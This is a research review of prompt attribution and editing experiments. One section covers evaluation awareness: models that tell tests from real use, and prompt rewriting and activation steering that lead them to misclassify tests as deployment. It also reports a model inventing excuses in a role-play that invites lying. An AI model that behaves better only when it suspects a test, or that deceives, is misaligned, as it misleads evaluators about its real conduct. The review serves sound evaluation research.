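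The most common reduced question, in 40% of cases, was an empty one, with the model giving its original answer from the passage alone. This suggests that a model may have a default answer for a passage, so removing all the words from a question that asks for that answer has no effect. This explanation is simpler than a hidden meaning in words like "did".

Defaults can't explain everything, because reduced questions also worked better than randomly shortened ones on models trained on other datasets. Longpre and colleagues think that some of the remaining words carry useful information that people don't recognise. In their tests, fine-tuning models to avoid confident answers on reduced questions made the reductions easier for people to understand but lowered the average F1 on 12 other datasets by 2.7 points, so reductions that make sense to people aren't a sign of a better model.

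### Reduction on newer models

Tests on newer models shorten the prompt in a similar way, but do not check whether people can still understand it. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) removed tokens from ordinary prompts as long as the model's continuation stayed the same. More than 99.5% of the prompts could be shortened, by 23.8 tokens on average. Function words and punctuation were the easiest to remove, which is far less puzzling than the removal of "Broncos".

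*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) tested six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt contained a 1,749-character worked example of turning programming requests into logical formulas. The search removed large pieces of the example first, then smaller ones, and kept a removal only if the formulas for two test inputs stayed the same.

On average, the models needed only about a third of the example. With sampling switched off, 38% of the example was removed for Mistral-Small-24B and 87% for Llama-3.3-70B. Labels and statements of requirements remained most often, and Alfageeh and colleagues call these the causal core of the prompt.

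That description is too strong for a search that stops at the first result it can't shorten further. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the search removed 70% of the example with sampling switched off and 56% with moderate sampling. The shorter version worked on none of the other five models, while the longer one worked on all of them, with an average accuracy of 93%. The study also covers only one worked example, so it is weak evidence about prompts in general.

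### Sufficient, necessary and used

All these searches find text that is sufficient, meaning that the model gives the original answer on that text alone. The sufficiency measure in deletion tests applies the same criterion to highlighted tokens. Text is necessary if removing it from the full input changes the answer. Sufficient text may not be necessary, because another passage may contain the same information. When an answer depends on two facts in different places, the passage containing one of them may be necessary but not sufficient.

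In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the question is what year a paper was published. Two parts of the paper support the answer. A third, in the reference list, gives the same year for a different paper. BLIP could return any of the three, and each would pass its test. For this reason, BLIP can also return several sets for the user to compare. Searching for one set costs about 1.3 times as much as the original question, and searching for five costs about 1.8 times as much.

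Text that is enough to reproduce the answer may also have nothing to do with how the model reached it. If the question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone gives the right result, although averaging the full list requires all five numbers. A model that already knows the answer may need no text at all, and asking the question once without the document can test for this.

To test whether the sufficient sentences are also necessary, the tester removes them, keeps everything else, and runs the model once more. If the answer stays the same, the remaining text is sufficient too. If the answer changes, every other sufficient set must share at least one sentence with the removed set, assuming that adding sentences to a sufficient set never changes the answer. A set that shared none would still be in the text and would produce the answer.

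Removal can also miss words that the model uses. The model answered the question about the Broncos correctly without the team's name, perhaps because their practice ground was its default answer. A tester could replace "Broncos" with "Panthers" to check whether the model uses the name. If the answer changed to the Panthers' practice ground, the model would evidently be using the name, even though it didn't need it to answer the original question.

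## Editing prompts at the tokens a method picks out

If an attribution method correctly finds the words that lead a model to an insulting answer, changing those words should make the answer less insulting. Several research teams have used such edits to show that their attribution scores are useful. But some edits work almost anywhere in a prompt, so a successful edit is weak evidence for the scores until researchers compare it with the same edit at other positions.

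### Blanking toxic cues and inserting a word

Zhang and colleagues tried two prompt edits on Mistral-7B. They chose which tokens to edit with attention bias optimization (ABO), their method from the needle test, and with three older methods. The first edit was meant to make the model's writing less toxic. They took 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scored each prompt token for its influence on a list of offensive words. Then they replaced the highest-scoring tokens with blank spaces, let the model write up to 20 tokens, and measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic rating service.

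The second edit changed one token in each of 5,000 neutral prompts. To get negative text, they looked for the token that did most to favour positive words over negative ones, and replaced it with the word "negative". To get positive text, they did the reverse. An automatic classifier judged the sentiment of the output. The results are averages over three runs, without error bars:

| Method that chose the tokens | Mean toxicity | Negative outputs after inserting "negative" | Positive outputs after inserting "positive" |
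|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.53 | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| TDD | 0.36 | 75.4% | 59.9% |
| TokenSHAP | 0.41 | 80.2% | 68.3% |
| AT2 | 0.28 | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| ABO | 0.24 | 89.7% | 81.5% |

The toxicity edit only removes words, so it works much like a deletion test. ABO's lead over TokenSHAP suggests that the choice of tokens matters, if both methods blanked the same number, which Zhang and colleagues do not specify. This lead doesn't show that TokenSHAP did better than chance, because blanking any two words of a short prompt may change what the model writes.

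The sentiment edit is harder to interpret because the word it adds carries sentiment. "Negative" could make the next sentence gloomier from almost any position, even if the word it replaced had no influence. The differences between methods suggest that position matters, but the best positions may simply be good places to add new evidence, as in the tests with rewriting editors. The tables don't include random positions, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 53.6% to 89.7% is due to ABO's scores. The ranking of the methods also depends on the edit, as AT2 came second at reducing toxicity but last at producing negative text.

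Zhang and colleagues also changed the model's attention instead of the prompt. They collected 50 school mathematics problems that a reasoning model had answered wrongly after misreading the question. One problem involved 25% of the remaining dancers in a class, but the model had calculated 25% of the whole class. They picked the overlooked words by hand ("remaining" in this example) and raised the model's attention on them. The model then solved 45 of the 50 problems. This is not evidence about attribution scores, because no attribution method chose the words. The experiment also had no control to show how many problems the model would have solved on a second try, or with extra attention on other words.

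### The same edits at random positions

*Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) had introduced both edits to demonstrate TDD. Its experiments used GPT-2, a much weaker model than Mistral-7B, but included the control that is missing for Mistral-7B.

TDD follows the next-word prediction as the prompt grows. Let r(i) be the total probability of the target words after the first i tokens, minus the total probability of the alternative words. The forward version of TDD is

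score(i) = r(i) − r(i − 1), with score(1) = r(1)

The backward version starts with the last token and adds the earlier ones one at a time. For the edits, Feng and colleagues summed the two scores.

They compared TDD's choices with two controls. One gave the tokens random scores. The other swapped the target and alternative words, which reverses the sign of every score, so it edited the tokens TDD ranks lowest.

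| Tokens edited | Mean toxicity | Negative outputs | Positive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 48% | 52% |
| Lowest TDD scores | 0.33 | 80% | 71% |
| Random | 0.31 | 81% | 72% |
| Highest contrastive gradient times input | 0.26 | 85% | 75% |
| Highest contrastive gradient norm | 0.24 | 84% | 70% |
| Highest TDD scores | 0.20 | 87% | 78% |

Replacing randomly chosen tokens achieved 62% of TDD's reduction in toxicity, 85% of its gain in negative outputs and 77% of its gain in positive ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that TDD performs better mainly because it finds the right tokens, not because it substitutes a token. That reasonably explains its lead over random choice, but substitution alone produced most of the total change. For positive outputs, the gradient norm did slightly worse than random choice.

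TDD's lead is small but probably not due to chance. With 5,000 prompts and one continuation for each, the difference between 87% and 81% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

Random blanking may reduce toxicity so well because the prompts are short. They typically have 10 to 15 tokens, including two or three that trigger toxic text, and the edit blanked 15% of the tokens. In a 12-token prompt with three triggers, two random blanks hit at least one trigger 45% of the time. Random blanking even reduced toxicity more than blocking GPT-2 from writing the listed words, which left toxicity at 0.36.

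The row for the lowest scores is less informative for toxicity than for sentiment. In the toxicity edit, every word not on the offensive list counted as an alternative, so r(i) equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a listed word. If p is 0.02, r(i) is −0.96. The forward version gives a score of this size to the first token and the backward version gives one to the last, while the tokens in between get only small differences. If the program follows the published formulas, TDD hardly ever blanks the first or last token and the swapped version usually blanks both, so the comparison partly measures the effect of position.

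The methods in the Mistral-7B comparison might not all have beaten random choice. TDD raised the share of negative outputs by only 22 points on Mistral-7B, while random edits raised it by 33 points on GPT-2, although results on GPT-2 don't necessarily carry over to Mistral-7B.

### Rewriting prompts so that models don't recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test, which would make the results misleading. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used attribution to find the words that give a test away. They worked with two Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium, in four steps:

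1. A language model wrote 300 prompts, some in the style of a benchmark and some in the style of real work. One asked for the probability of drawing a heart from a pack of cards and listed four options. Its counterpart came from someone checking the same exercise for a tutoring app.
2. Phi-3 had to classify each prompt with one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment".
3. Integrated gradients, with a zero baseline and 50 points on the path, scored the tokens. The target score was the logit of "Evaluation" minus the logit of "Deployment".
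4. The researchers combined each token's scores across all prompts and dropped tokens that appeared fewer than three times. They called the tokens with the strongest positive scores promoters and those with the strongest negative scores inhibitors.

The top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the total signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. In the smaller model, features such as the option label "[B]" and the phrase "Evaluate the Python expression" had high scores. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model matches surface patterns, while the larger one uses the context as a whole.

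The attribution scores are weak evidence for this. They cover two models from one family, and the study reports no deletion test and no check that the scores add up to the change in the target score. Ye and colleagues found that gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, so noise could partly explain the flatter distribution in Phi-3 Medium.

The models' written explanations are consistent with the scores. Another language model judged that format or artificial-looking details were the main reason in 90% of Phi-3 Mini's explanations and 60% of Phi-3 Medium's. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that such explanations may not match the model's internal computation.

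The researchers grouped the promoters and inhibitors by theme into a dictionary, which a language model used to rewrite test prompts. They also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with being tested. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which the model's answer changed from "Evaluation" to "Deployment", out of 200 that the models had confidently recognised as tests.

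| Model | Editing | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5 | 17.5 | 66.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5 | 23.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0 | 15.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 39.0 | 25.5 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5 | 39.0 | 70.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0 | 41.0 | 78.0 |
| Average | 48.2 | 27.0 | 70.5 |

Editing worked better on the three smallest models, where it averaged 54%, than on the three largest, where it averaged 42.5%. The combination did somewhat better than one would expect from two independent methods. If editing flips a share e of the prompts and steering flips a share s, independence predicts

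1 − (1 − e)(1 − s)

for the two together, which averages 62.5% over the six models. The observed average was 70.5%.

None of this shows that the dictionary helped. Singh and Chaudhary describe an editor that replaces promoters with inhibitors, but the instructions in their appendix include no list of promoters. The editor received inhibitor phrases as inspiration and general instructions to make the prompt sound like real-world use, invent realistic names and remove the language of testing. A capable language model could follow the general instructions without a dictionary. The paper and its appendices report no control with random phrases or unguided rewriting, so attribution may have contributed much of the 48.2% or none of it.

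The editor also added new evidence that the text came from a real company. The model's reasoning about one rewritten sentiment task mentions a customer success representative called Alex and a diner at La Petite Table. Details like these would persuade many human readers too.

Singh and Chaudhary's "behavioral flip rate" measures only how often the model's stated classification changes. They did not test whether models that answered "Deployment" then did the task differently, for example by being less honest or less careful.

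### Controls in related studies

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) measured how models behaved when prompts were rewritten to resemble real use more closely. They started with 371 role-playing prompts that invite the model to lie. To rate how much each prompt resembled real use, they used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest rating, or the original if no version scored higher. The rate of deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average across six models.

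The study has a random control only for the probe's ratings. The probe rated 14.8% of the original prompts above the threshold for real use, compared with 15.1% after random changes to sentences and 26.4% after the guided rewriting. In the guided rewriting, unlike the control, Claude had instructions to imitate real use and the probe then picked the best of its seven attempts. Keeping one of the seven at random would have separated the effect of the instructions from the effect of the selection.

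The rewriting also changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who missed a deadline and has to answer the manager. Claude Opus 4.1 invented technical problems as an excuse. In the rewritten prompt, the employee asks for advice on what to tell the manager, and the same model recommended honesty. Recommending honesty is different from being honest while playing a character with a motive to lie, so the fall in deception may have little to do with whether the model suspected a test.

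Format is another possible confound. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, then used a language model to turn chat messages into benchmark-style questions without calling them a test. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as evaluation. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

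Small side effects of rewriting also made a big difference. Some of the new questions accidentally included an answer, and the probe labelled only 55–70% of the questions as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers.

A second probe, trained on examples of both purposes in both formats, mislabelled only 7.2% of the converted messages. It may have learned to recognise a prompt's purpose or, more simply, the writing style of the one model that produced all the benchmark-style chat messages. Either way, a study of guided rewriting needs a version that changes only the format, because removing the multiple-choice options may be enough to flip the label.

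*SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fuller record of what each edit does, though it doesn't use token scores. It improves a prompt made up of numbered steps. In one call, a language model examines the system's mistakes and identifies the part of the prompt to change, and a second call rewrites the prompt. The system then records which training examples the edit newly fixed and which it newly broke. This record shows both the benefit and the harm of an edit, but it can't show whether changing a different step would have worked equally well.

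Testing whether attribution helps choose which tokens to edit requires a comparison with random tokens. In the iFlip experiment, giving the editor the words that token attribution ranked as most important had no clear advantage over giving it random words.

### A design that isolates the value of attribution

The effect of a guided edit has two parts:

f(top) − f(unedited) = [f(random) − f(unedited)] + [f(top) − f(random)]

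Here f is the share of outputs with the desired property, such as negative sentiment. The first bracket is the effect of making this kind of edit at all, and the second is the added effect of choosing the position by attribution. For negative outputs on GPT-2, the first was 33 points and the second was 6.

The second part still mixes two things. The method may have found a word the model relied on, or it may have found a place where any new word has a strong effect. To separate them, a tester needs several replacement words. For the sentiment edit, the test could use 500 prompts and go as follows:

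1. In each prompt, select the token with the highest score, the one with the lowest score and five random ones. The random tokens should be about as far from the end of the prompt as the top one, because the last words often have a strong effect on what comes next.
2. Replace each selected token in turn with four different words, two negative ones such as "negative" and "awful", and two neutral ones such as "local" and "recent". Every edit then changes exactly one token.
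3. Generate ten continuations of each edited prompt and of the original. Classify only the continuation, so that the inserted word itself doesn't count.

This takes 145,000 short continuations, which is affordable for a small model. Suppose the original prompts lead to negative text 50% of the time, and the edits give these invented results:

| Position | Neutral word inserted | Negative word inserted |
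|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 54% | 87% |
| Random | 51% | 81% |
| Lowest score | 50% | 76% |

With negative words, the top position beats a random one by 6 points. With neutral words it beats a random one by 3 points, and this is the effect of losing the original word. The other 3 points are the extra effect of a negative word at the top position:

(87 − 54) − (81 − 51) = 3

Only the first 3 points are evidence that the method found a token the model had relied on. The other 3 are useful for steering the model, but they aren't evidence of which tokens it relied on in the original prompt.

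These effects are small, so each edited prompt needs to be sampled repeatedly. With one continuation per prompt, a comparison of 87% and 81% over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Ten continuations per prompt could reduce this to about 0.7 points, but only if all the noise comes from sampling. Prompts also differ from each other, so the tester should calculate the error from differences between whole prompts and not treat the 5,000 continuations as independent.

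Rewriting with a language model needs a similar comparison. The editor should get the same general instructions each time, plus either inhibitor phrases, random phrases from real-work prompts, or no phrases. The tester should also limit how much the editor changes and check where the changes fall. With 200 prompts and flip rates near 50%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so a dictionary that raised the flip rate by 5 points could easily go unnoticed. To find out whether a model's behavior changes along with its label, the tester would have to keep the wording of the task identical, change only the text around it, and compare what the model does.
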